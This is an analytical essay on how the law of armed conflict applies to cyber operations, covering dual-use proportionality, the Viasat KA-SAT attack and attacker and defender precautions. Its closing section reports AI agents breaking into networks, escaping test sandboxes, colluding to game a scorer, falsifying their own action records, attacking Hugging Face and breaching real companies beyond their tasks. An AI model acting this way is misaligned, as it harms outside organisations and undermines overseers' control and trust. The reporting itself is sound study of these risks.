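Suppose an army and 5,000 households share a telephone exchange, and the enemy disables it. Everyone agrees that the attacker must count the death of someone who couldn't make an emergency call because the exchange was down, or an injury to a passer-by in the explosion. People disagree about whether the households' loss of the exchange also counts, even if nobody outside it is hurt and nothing else is damaged. The ICRC's experts called this question "internal proportionality" because it concerns the civilian use or part of the target itself. Harm to people and other objects is "external".

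When weighing civilian harm, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian part of a dual-use object. Just Security describes this position as applying at least when an attacker cannot hit one part of the object without damaging the rest. Kuplic and Sawmiller's article adds Denmark, and notes that these states may still choose to restrict attacks further as a matter of policy. The argument is that the treaty rule mentions damage to civilian objects, and an object that has become a military objective is no longer civilian. On this view, an army that bombs a data centre containing both military and civilian servers does not have to weigh damage to the civilian servers, though it must weigh harm to the staff. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual said that harm to civilians who knowingly worked in places such as munitions factories would not prohibit an attack,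 but the Pentagon changed this in December 2016.

The ICRC holds that an attacker must also weigh harm to the civilian part or use of the object, and most of the experts at its meeting agreed. Otherwise, a minor military use could remove all protection from something a whole city depends on. One expert said that an attacker must consider a radio tower's civilian communications even if military use has made the tower a lawful target. Military manuals from the Netherlands and Norway support this view, as do even some American documents. A 2013 American manual on joint targeting says that commanders must "carefully" balance civilian needs for electricity or telecommunications against the military benefits of attacking a dual-use object.

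In the leading case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges found in 2013 that the Old Bridge in Mostar was a military objective because the Bosnian army needed it to supply its front line. They still held its destruction disproportionate because it cut residents off from food and medicine and had a serious psychological effect on the population. The appeal judges entered no conviction for the destruction because the bridge was a military objective, and they did not say whether the trial judges had been right about proportionality, so the case is weak authority. Much of the harm could also have counted as external, since people without food and medicine may die.

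Gillard takes a middle position. She sees no legal basis for weighing damage to the dual-use object itself, but would count any deaths, injuries or damage to other objects that follow from the loss of its civilian function. She notes that the duty of constant care still applies to the rest. Her reading fits the text of the rule best, but the ICRC's fits its purpose better, particularly where a target has physically separate parts, such as racks of servers, some of which the army never uses.

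The dispute affects cyber operations more than bombing. Kolb and Germanier, international lawyers at the University of Geneva, argue in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025) that a bomb usually damages things around its target, so there is harm outside the target to weigh even if nobody counts harm to its civilian part. Malicious code seldom damages neighbouring objects. They found only two known cyberattacks that could have had such effects, one on a German steel mill in 2014 and one on an Iranian steel plant in 2022. By contrast, the CyberPeace Institute has counted 510 disruptive cyberattacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia during their war.

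These figures overstate how often the dispute matters. Kolb and Germanier treat a hospital patient's death after an attack on a power station as partly internal harm, but the United States would count that death too. The same is true of their example of a June 2024 cyberattack that disrupted blood services at London hospitals and contributed to one death. Many of the 697 disruptive attacks may have caused only inconvenience. Their main point still holds. When code disables a shared system and nobody dies, the loss of the system itself may be the only harm, and on the American and Israeli view there may be nothing to weigh against the military advantage.

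### Weighing the attack on Viasat

To apply the rule to KA-SAT, assume that the attackers were Russian, that they were aiming at Ukrainian military communications, and that the harm to everyone else was incidental. Assume also that the part of the network serving ordinary consumers was a single dual-use object. Treating each modem as a separate object would be more accurate, but the single-object assumption is the most favourable to Russia and makes the effect of the dispute over internal proportionality easiest to see.

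The military advantage is the same whichever view of harm one takes. It depends on what Russian planners could reasonably have anticipated, not on what the attack achieved. Since the Ukrainian forces' contracts for KA-SAT service were public, a planner might reasonably have expected to cut some units off from their commanders as the invasion began. Victor Zhora later said that the army relied mainly on land lines. If the planners knew this, they could have expected only to remove a backup. If they hoped to force commanders onto land lines that missiles could then destroy, the advantage was less direct, because it depended on further strikes. Russia could count that advantage by treating the attack and the strikes as one operation, but it would then also have to count the civilian harm from the strikes.

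Most of the harm was easy to foresee. Before sending out the wiper, the intruders had used a Viasat server to check how many modems were online, so they could expect tens of thousands of connections to fail. Given how the wiper worked, they had little reason to expect a quick recovery. The effect on Enercon's wind turbines was harder to predict, since even Viasat did not know that a large wind farm depended on the service. A reasonable planner would still have expected some businesses to control remote equipment by satellite, and perhaps some emergency services to rely on satellite links too.

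The table gives the result for each combination of views. "Civilian parts" means the civilian users' modems and the service they received.

| | Civilian parts of the target count | Civilian parts of the target do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Lost function counts as damage | On the scale: tens of thousands of lost civilian connections in Ukraine and elsewhere, loss of remote control over equipment such as turbines so far as foreseeable, and any foreseeable deaths or injuries. Result: arguably excessive if planners expected to cut only a backup link, but probably not if they expected to cripple command during the invasion. | On the scale: foreseeable loss of function outside the network, such as remote control of turbines, and any foreseeable deaths or injuries. The households' modems drop out. Result: almost certainly not excessive. |
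| Only physical damage counts | On the scale: any civilian modems that planners could expect to ruin physically, and any foreseeable deaths or injuries. Result: probably not an attack, so the rule does not apply. If it does apply, the harm is probably not excessive. | On the scale: any foreseeable deaths, injuries or physical damage outside the network. Result: probably not an attack. If it is one, the harm is almost certainly not excessive. |

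The ICRC's position is in the top left cell, and Israel's and Denmark's are in the bottom right. The United States is in the right-hand column but has not settled on a row. The bottom left combination is the least natural, because most of the ICRC's experts described the harm to a target's civilian part as including the end of its civilian use, and anyone who accepts that already treats a loss of function as harm.

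The table changes if each modem is a separate object. A family's modem in Germany is then a civilian object outside the target, like a house next to a bombed barracks, and its loss is external harm. Even a state that rejects internal proportionality would have to weigh that loss if it counts lost function as damage, so the top right cell becomes almost the same as the top left. For KA-SAT, the disagreement about lost function therefore matters more than the one about internal proportionality. For a drone strike on a shared data centre, internal proportionality matters more, because the servers are physically destroyed but stand inside one building that may be a single military objective.

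The answer is uncertain even in the top left cell. If the planners expected to disrupt Ukrainian command in the first hours of a full-scale invasion, many military lawyers would probably accept the loss of 40,000 connections, provided the planners had no reason to expect deaths. If they expected to remove only a backup, the same loss looks excessive, particularly since some customers were offline for weeks. There is no public evidence of what they expected. Proportionality compares the total harm with the total advantage, so it can permit an attack even though much of the harm, such as the lost connections outside Ukraine, served no purpose. The rules on precautions address whether the attackers could have spared those customers.

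## Precautions owed by the attacker and by the defender

Even if the harm the Viasat attackers caused was not excessive, the attack was unlawful if they could feasibly have achieved the same result while sparing the customers outside Ukraine. The duty to take such precautions comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. IIHL (2021), the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, divides the article into seven components. Two are constant care and the ban on excessive harm. Under the other five, an attacker must verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, choose the least dangerous of several similar targets, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and give warning. Customary law contains the same duties, and they cover malicious code as well as bombs. Article 58 places separate duties on the side under attack.

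### What "feasible" means

Most of these duties extend only to what is feasible. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* uses the definition from weapons treaties, in which feasible means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When Britain signed the Protocol, it declared that feasibility took account of circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests first. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain added humanitarian considerations, and Belgium, Italy and Spain adopted the same reading.

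The duty to take precautions is one of conduct, so an attacker who takes every practicable step in good faith may still hit the wrong target without breaking the rule. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor thought that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if the precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts this but adds that each incident still needs examining and that repeated failures oblige the attacker to change its methods. The committee's approach is harder to apply to malicious code, because a single release can reach tens of thousands of machines.

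The Protocol sets a different standard, "all reasonable" precautions, for operations at sea or in the air. According to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, the ordinary standard still governs any operation with effects on land. The ordinary standard therefore covers an attack that uses a satellite network to disable modems in people's houses.

### Verifying, choosing, cancelling and warning

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner sees no duty to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but an attacker must use the best means reasonably available. It must also check again if time passes between planning and attack. Rechecking matters for cloud computing because a provider may have moved an army's software to another building since the attacker last looked.

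Locating a device also does not identify its user. In Iraq in 2003, American forces tried to kill senior figures by tracing their satellite telephones. A telephone can change hands, and Quéguiner finds the practice difficult to reconcile with the rule of distinction. A modem's network address likewise does not show whether a military unit or a civilian business is using the connection. For cyber operations, the Cyber Law Toolkit suggests assessing beforehand how military and civilian networks connect, and identifying systems that serve specially protected objects, such as hospitals.

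Such checks take people and time. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, starts from press reports that AI tools helped American forces strike roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Reviewing half of those targets for 15 to 30 minutes each would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting commanders and legal advisers. Buzatu concludes that a person's presence somewhere in the process is poor evidence that this review took place, but does not conclude that nobody did it.

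The duty to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm covers timing and tactics as well as weapons. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to approach bridges in cities along their length, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall into the river instead of on houses.

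If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that involves the least danger to civilians. Quéguiner gives the example of a choice between a telephone exchange in a city and transmission lines at vital points far from any town. He expects this duty to matter more as networks become less centralised, because an attacker will find it harder to argue that it had to attack the exchange in the city. An attacker may also have a choice between a shared system and the enemy army's own equipment. If a headquarters reaches its cloud software through a single antenna, destroying the antenna might offer a similar military advantage to destroying the data centre.

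The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. This duty binds pilots as well as planners. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy under attack in Yugoslavia was military. They paused the bombing for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when its pilot reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the same campaign, a pilot noticed a church beside the radar he was attacking and steered his falling bomb into the woods.

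Somebody has to watch what code does after its release. An attacker may want to cut contact with the program to avoid detection, but Jensen (2013) argues in *Cyber Attacks* that the law makes no exception for fear of discovery. In his view, the duty of constant care requires a commander to keep oversight of a cyber tool and be ready to change the operation if it begins to harm civilians unlawfully.

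The duty to warn is more flexible, since it applies "unless circumstances do not permit". A cyber attacker can rarely give notice without telling the defender which vulnerability to fix. A warning before the bombing of a data centre would let staff leave and customers copy their files elsewhere, but it would also let the army move its own files. A warning can also lose its effect if the attack comes much later. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities about the Serbian television building on 12 April 1999 and bombed it on 23 April, by which time the threat no longer seemed plausible. Ignoring a warning does not make someone a target, so a bank that leaves its records in a threatened data centre keeps whatever protection it had.

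### When a cyber operation must replace a bomb

An attacker that can disable a data centre's military servers through the network may have no right to bomb the building. Just Security describes two less destructive alternatives: a cyber operation that blocks the army's access to its data or disables particular servers, and a strike on only the part of the building that houses the military servers. In the ICRC's view of dual-use objects, an attacker must use one of these alternatives if it is feasible and achieves the military purpose.

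The United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers inside such a building when deciding on precautions or assessing proportionality. An attacker that shares their view would still have to choose the cyber operation over a bomb if the bomb was likely to kill technicians or set fire to the building next door.

Writers disagree about whether the law ever requires an attacker to use a particular weapon. Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy precise weapons, even if it can afford them, but must use those it already has whenever that is practically possible. He concedes that most writers see no duty to use the most precise weapon available, and an Australian manual leaves the choice to the commander. Critics object that his view holds rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones. He answers that feasibility already depends on each side's means, and that the rules exist to protect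 civilians, who gain nothing if a well-equipped army may be as careless as its enemy. His view seems right, and it applies equally to cyber operations. A state need not build a cyber force, but one that already has access to the enemy's cloud account must consider using that access.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. Access can take months to gain and can be lost when the victim changes a password. If an army needs the enemy's servers out of action for a month and its code would stop them for only an hour, the code cannot replace a bomb. A cyber operation can also disrupt more lives than a bomb. If only physical damage counts as harm, an operation that cuts off a million people may count as harmless, while a bomb that wrecks a few racks of civilian servers does not. On that reading, the duty to minimise harm could push an attacker towards the far more disruptive option.

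### Precautions written into code

A self-spreading program may reach machines its developers have never seen, whereas a bomber crew can look at the target before releasing a weapon. Many of the precautions therefore have to be built into the program itself.

Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, copied itself widely but ran its destructive part only after a series of checks. The security company Symantec found that it looked for Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from either of two manufacturers. It then waited until the motors were running at speeds suited to uranium centrifuges. An infected USB stick could pass the program to no more than three computers, and the program was set to stop spreading on a date in June 2012. Its makers evidently knew the plant well, and Jensen reports that they seem to have used a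 second program, Flame, to map Iranian networks in secret.

Stuxnet spread much further than its makers presumably intended. Jensen thinks this at least raises the question of whether they took constant care, although nobody reported damage elsewhere. The attack was not part of a recognised armed conflict, so it illustrates a containment technique but sets no precedent under Article 57.

NotPetya had no comparable limits. On 27 June 2017 its makers, whom the United States and Britain later identified as the Russian military, sent it out in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used to file their taxes. Using M.E.Doc concentrated the first infections in Ukraine but did not separate military from civilian users. Once inside a network, NotPetya copied itself to other machines using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims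 could not recover their files even if they paid.

Companies' internal networks carried NotPetya from their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than ten billion dollars. NotPetya's makers could have added a check on whose network it had entered, a limit on the number of copies, or an end date. The program already looked for certain antivirus products and changed its behaviour when it found them, so they knew how to make it test its surroundings. Since 2017, nobody who releases self-copying code of this kind can plausibly call its spread unforeseeable.

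### Whether the Viasat attackers could have spared other countries

Viasat's management system sent AcidRain to the modems. Unlike NotPetya, AcidRain did not copy itself from one device to another, so any selection among modems had to take place in that system, before they received the program.

Part of the answer is public. Operators could configure each customer's modem remotely, and the damage stayed within one partition of the network. In the following weeks, the attackers kept particular terminals offline, so by then they could target individual terminals.

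It is a fairly strong inference that the attackers could have picked out the modems in Ukraine on the first morning. A system that manages thousands of subscriptions has to distinguish between them. KA-SAT also covers its territory with 82 beams, each serving one region, and the ground equipment must track which beam a modem is using. Someone in control of that equipment could probably have sorted the modems roughly by region, although beams near the border would have included some customers in neighbouring countries. Viasat later linked most of the affected modems to certain regions, customer groups and functions, which may mean that the attackers did some sorting or may only reflect how the partition was organised.

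It is unclear whether the intruders could have targeted the attack more narrowly. Only about twelve hours passed between their first known attempt to log in to the Turin management centre and the mass failure, which may have left them little time to learn how the system identified customers. Viasat has not published the commands they sent or described the options available to them. Picking out the Ukrainian army would also have been much harder than picking out Ukraine, since Viasat itself often did not know who the users were.

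If the attackers could have limited the wiper to Ukraine, failing to do so breached the duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm, assuming that wiping a modem is an attack. This holds even if "feasible" is read to give great weight to military success, because sparing a household in France would not have reduced Russia's advantage in Ukraine. If the attackers could not have limited it, the attack was indiscriminate, so lack of control is no defence.

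The attackers may also have had a less destructive method. The later operations kept terminals offline by exploiting the network's protocols, apparently without erasing anything. The same technique might have interrupted Ukrainian military communications on the first morning and left the modems intact. Russia could answer that Viasat's staff might have restored a blocked connection within hours, whereas a wiped modem had to be replaced or reprogrammed. That argument gives some support for wiping the army's modems, but none for wiping those of families and businesses.

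### What the defender owes

Article 58 binds the side whose territory or systems are under attack. To the maximum extent feasible, it must endeavour to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take the other precautions needed to protect civilians under its control. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) observes that lawyers have paid much less attention to this duty than to the attacker's duties. Some states thought the duty unrealistic when they negotiated the Protocol. Switzerland, the strongest opponent, pointed out that most of its people live in the valleys where any fighting would take place.

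The defender's duty to take precautions applies in peacetime too, since an army cannot easily move a depot or a data centre once fighting starts. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) makes this point about where states place data centres and how they protect them, decisions that may determine the risks civilians face in a later war. The attacker remains bound by its own obligations even if the defender neglects this duty.

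Breaching Article 58 also carries no individual criminal liability, unlike using civilians as human shields, which Article 51 prohibits absolutely. Quéguiner thinks that deliberately placing a military objective among civilians can fall under that ban. An army that stored its files beside hospital records in the hope of deterring an attack would come close to breaching it. But the ban concerns the presence or movement of civilians, and the army would be using the patients' records as a shield, not the patients themselves.

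The most effective precaution is for armed forces to stay out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea set up a Defense Integrated Data Center for its military documents, and according to Just Security a North Korean attack on it in 2017 left civilian data and services untouched. Israel argues that the big technology companies offer processors and storage that its own data centres cannot match. An army that needs a company's equipment can ask for it to be housed separately. Amazon, for instance, supplies the Pentagon with self-contained modular data centres for use where there is little infrastructure. If that is impossible, the army can at least keep its software out of the centres that hold health or banking data, so that an attack on its files does not also stop a hospital or a payment system.

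The type of separation matters because the attacker may use either code or explosives. Separating customers by software can help stop malware from spreading between them, but it does not protect them from a drone that sets the building on fire. Buzatu says armed forces should separate their cloud infrastructure from civilian infrastructure as far as feasible and otherwise strictly compartmentalise their data, AI models and supporting software. She adds that vendor promises and contract clauses are not enough. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation, and whether a data centre's host state, the state that benefits from it or the company should take any added steps to protect it. Companies built these sites as commercial premises. Many are the size of a small city, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to defend.

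The defender's duty under Article 58 covers only civilians under its control, which leaves a gap when the defender rents capacity abroad. Ukraine owed this duty to the Ukrainian households that shared the consumer partition of KA-SAT with its soldiers, but not to subscribers in Germany. If Ukrainian units had used a separate partition, as the government customers managed directly by Viasat did, the attackers would have had less reason to attack the consumer one. Nobody has shown that such a partition was available to them at a price Ukraine could afford, so there is little basis for saying that Ukraine breached the duty.

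### The "reverse distinction" charge

David Koplow, an American law professor, argued in 2022 that the United States breaks this rule in space. According to the summary in *State Practice and Military Objectives* (Beaulieu 2023), he argues that placing military equipment or functions on civilian satellites invites the enemy to attack them, and that Article 58 obliges states to protect civilian objects from that danger. Koplow calls the duty "reverse distinction" because it requires the defender to keep military objects separate from the civilian ones that an attacker must distinguish them from.

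Beaulieu, a US Air Force lawyer, replies first that a satellite is a single object, all of which may become a military objective once an army uses it. That would leave no separate civilian object on board for Article 58 to protect. This reply is unconvincing because Article 58 also protects civilians themselves against the dangers of military operations, including people on the ground who depend on the satellite for emergency calls. Beaulieu's reading would also let an army escape the duty by merging its equipment with civilian equipment so completely that nobody could separate them.

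His other reply, based on state practice, is stronger. The United States, China, Russia and India all use civil or commercial satellites for military purposes, and such use is growing. When Ukraine used Starlink to direct drones in 2022, no government formally protested that the arrangement was unlawful. In March 2022 Russia's space agency refused to launch OneWeb's satellites without a guarantee that nobody would use them for military purposes, but Beaulieu found no official Russian complaint that such use broke the law. Russian diplomats did object at the United Nations that autumn, warning that "quasi-civilian" satellites could become legitimate targets. This was more a threat to attack shared satellites than a claim that Article 58 forbids sharing them.

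Consistent practice counts in interpreting a treaty, but it does not show that Article 58 does not apply to satellites. States may tolerate shared satellites because separate ones are too expensive. If so, the duty applies but is limited by what is feasible, and it demands more as separation becomes cheaper. A state that can afford its own military satellites would find it harder to justify putting weapons guidance on a satellite that also carries ambulance calls. Koplow's charge is too broad if it condemns every shared satellite, but it may be right about particular ones. Beaulieu himself thinks an armed attack on a commercial satellite could quickly harden the rules, and he advises the United States to be ready to shape them to suit its long-term interests.

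## What autonomous AI agents can do in cyber operations

The wiper that disabled the KA-SAT modems did only what its programmers had written, so people made every choice about whom to spare before releasing it. If an army released an autonomous agent instead, the software would make some of those choices during the attack. How much this strains the law depends on how much of an operation agents can carry out alone and whether they stay within the limits people set. Tests and incidents in 2026 produced a good deal of evidence on both questions.

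### Breaking into a network without help

Intruders usually work in stages. They look for exposed machines, get into one, collect passwords and use them to reach other machines, until they have the administrator rights that give them control of the network. They can then copy data, change settings or erase files. AI agents have carried out every stage up to copying data, in tests and in real intrusions.

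The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI found that a later version of the model completed all 32 steps of this attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

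AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for the models to find. It then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, without one. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The agents' only objective was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

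GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber capability.

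AISI also estimates the length of the longest task that models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

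A company such as OpenAI can refuse to serve an army, but anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The Decoder reports that these models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones and cost far less to run. A test that cost about $85 with an Anthropic model cost $1.19 with the cheapest open one, the Chinese DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the gap holds, any army could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that earlier progress by open models does not show whether they will match the most recent jumps.

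### What the tests leave out

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. This caveat matters less for war than for crime, because a state that ran its own model would face no such safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several more important limitations from AISI's technical report. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff watched the network or responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A mistake in its router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the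 results.

The most important gap in the Zero Energy evidence is the lack of human defenders. During the KA-SAT attack, Viasat's staff fought back and the attackers had to change their methods. Zero Energy is strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a well-built network that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence about a network whose operators fight back. RUSI, a British defence research institute, mentions a Stanford study of live company networks in which an agent outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in). This suggests that the ability carries over to real systems, though an authorised test is still easier than attacking an alert enemy.

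These ranges also provide little evidence of whether an agent can spare civilians. Zero Energy had no real users, and its objective was to recover one administrator credential. An agent could score perfectly without working out who owned a server or who would suffer if the server failed.

### Spying and theft

The best-documented real use by a state remains the espionage campaign that hackers ran through Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude in roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Anthropic's figures in The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated mostly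 by AI (Smith, 2025, *Fortune*).

The percentage measures the software's share of the work, and people still chose the targets. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An army that relied on such an agent to confirm that a server was military would have to allow for the same errors. The account comes only from Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the model and could see what it had done, which outside investigators can seldom do.

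By autumn 2026 the practice had spread well beyond one group. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual review, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it run them. Security professionals had designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences.

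The NCSC stressed that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness. They worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions may be built for stealth. It thought ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. This assessment of the agents' abilities is more modest than AISI's, but both can be right, because criminals were mostly using cheap models against careless organisations, while AISI was testing the best models against a careful one.

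The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the FBI, attackers have used agents at stages from reconnaissance to data theft, in campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI named no victims or culprits. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

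The FBI's main example is Artex, an open-source framework released in July 2026. The FBI had earlier warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. GitHub no longer hosted the code after 8 October, but a count found 7,596 internet-visible Artex control panels that first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and professional testers.

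### From copying data to causing damage

The operations in these accounts were mainly spying and theft. In most states' view, copying files is not an attack under IHL, even if an agent does it without human help during a war, though wiping a server may be.

In August 2026, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written scripts to study Siemens controllers at industrial sites in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Such controllers run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries, and Stuxnet also attacked Siemens equipment. The agencies said misuse could damage equipment or cause accidents, but they described only reconnaissance and preparation. People appear to have used AI to develop the tools, which is closer to AI assistance than to autonomy. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts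 AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

The absence of destruction probably reflects the attackers' aims more than the software's limits. The KA-SAT attackers could send out their wiper once they controlled the management network. An agent that can gain administrator control of a network can therefore do much of what a destructive attack on that network requires. Damaging a turbine or a centrifuge also requires understanding the physical process, as Stuxnet's makers did. The Cooling Tower results suggest that the best models can sometimes succeed against systems that control physical processes, at least in simulation.

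### Whether an agent has attacked in a war

None of the reports and warnings above describes an attack by an autonomous agent as part of the wars in Ukraine or Iran, so the public record appears to contain no wartime attack of this kind. The AI tools that American forces reportedly used in striking Iran helped people choose targets for conventional weapons.

Hackers have used malware that relies on AI during the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that hackers had sent government offices a program that used a language model to write its commands. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The commands were for spying, and they gathered information about the computer and collected documents. The program was closer to a script than to an agent because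 its makers had written the prompts in advance.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Armies do not usually announce their cyber operations. The FBI named no culprits for the campaigns it described, so a warring state could have carried out some of them. Victims may also be unable to tell whether a person approved each step of an attack. The FBI lists signs of an agent at work, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords, but these only point to automation. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. If an army ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside company would hold the records.

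### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest evidence of how agents behave when nobody directs each step comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

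Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them on tasks they could not solve. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided further.

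On 11 July this effort turned into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

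Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, even though their written reasoning acknowledged that this was outside their assigned tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they went on to the attack because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not built that check, so the simpler cheat would apparently have worked.

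The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of it on a small scale. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

This happened in a test outside any war, and OpenAI had not ordered an attack on anyone's real systems. It is still relevant to war because the agents attacked without being given a hostile goal. They had a narrow goal that they could not reach by the permitted route, so they used an attack to reach it. A military agent that cannot reach its assigned target could be in much the same position.

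### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. In all four, the models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

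In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. In four runs the model found the real company online and broke in. It took passwords, reached a database of several hundred records and, according to Anthropic's September assessment, deleted some records. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because the exercise machines could reach it and the name matched. A shared name and a working connection are poor evidence that a target is legitimate, and Opus 4.7 hardly ever tested the assumption. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

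Another model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to infect the fictional company by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install software written in the Python programming language. In the roughly one hour that the package was available, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used passwords taken from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package. The effect resembles NotPetya's on a far smaller scale, since a shared distribution channel delivers code to whoever uses it.

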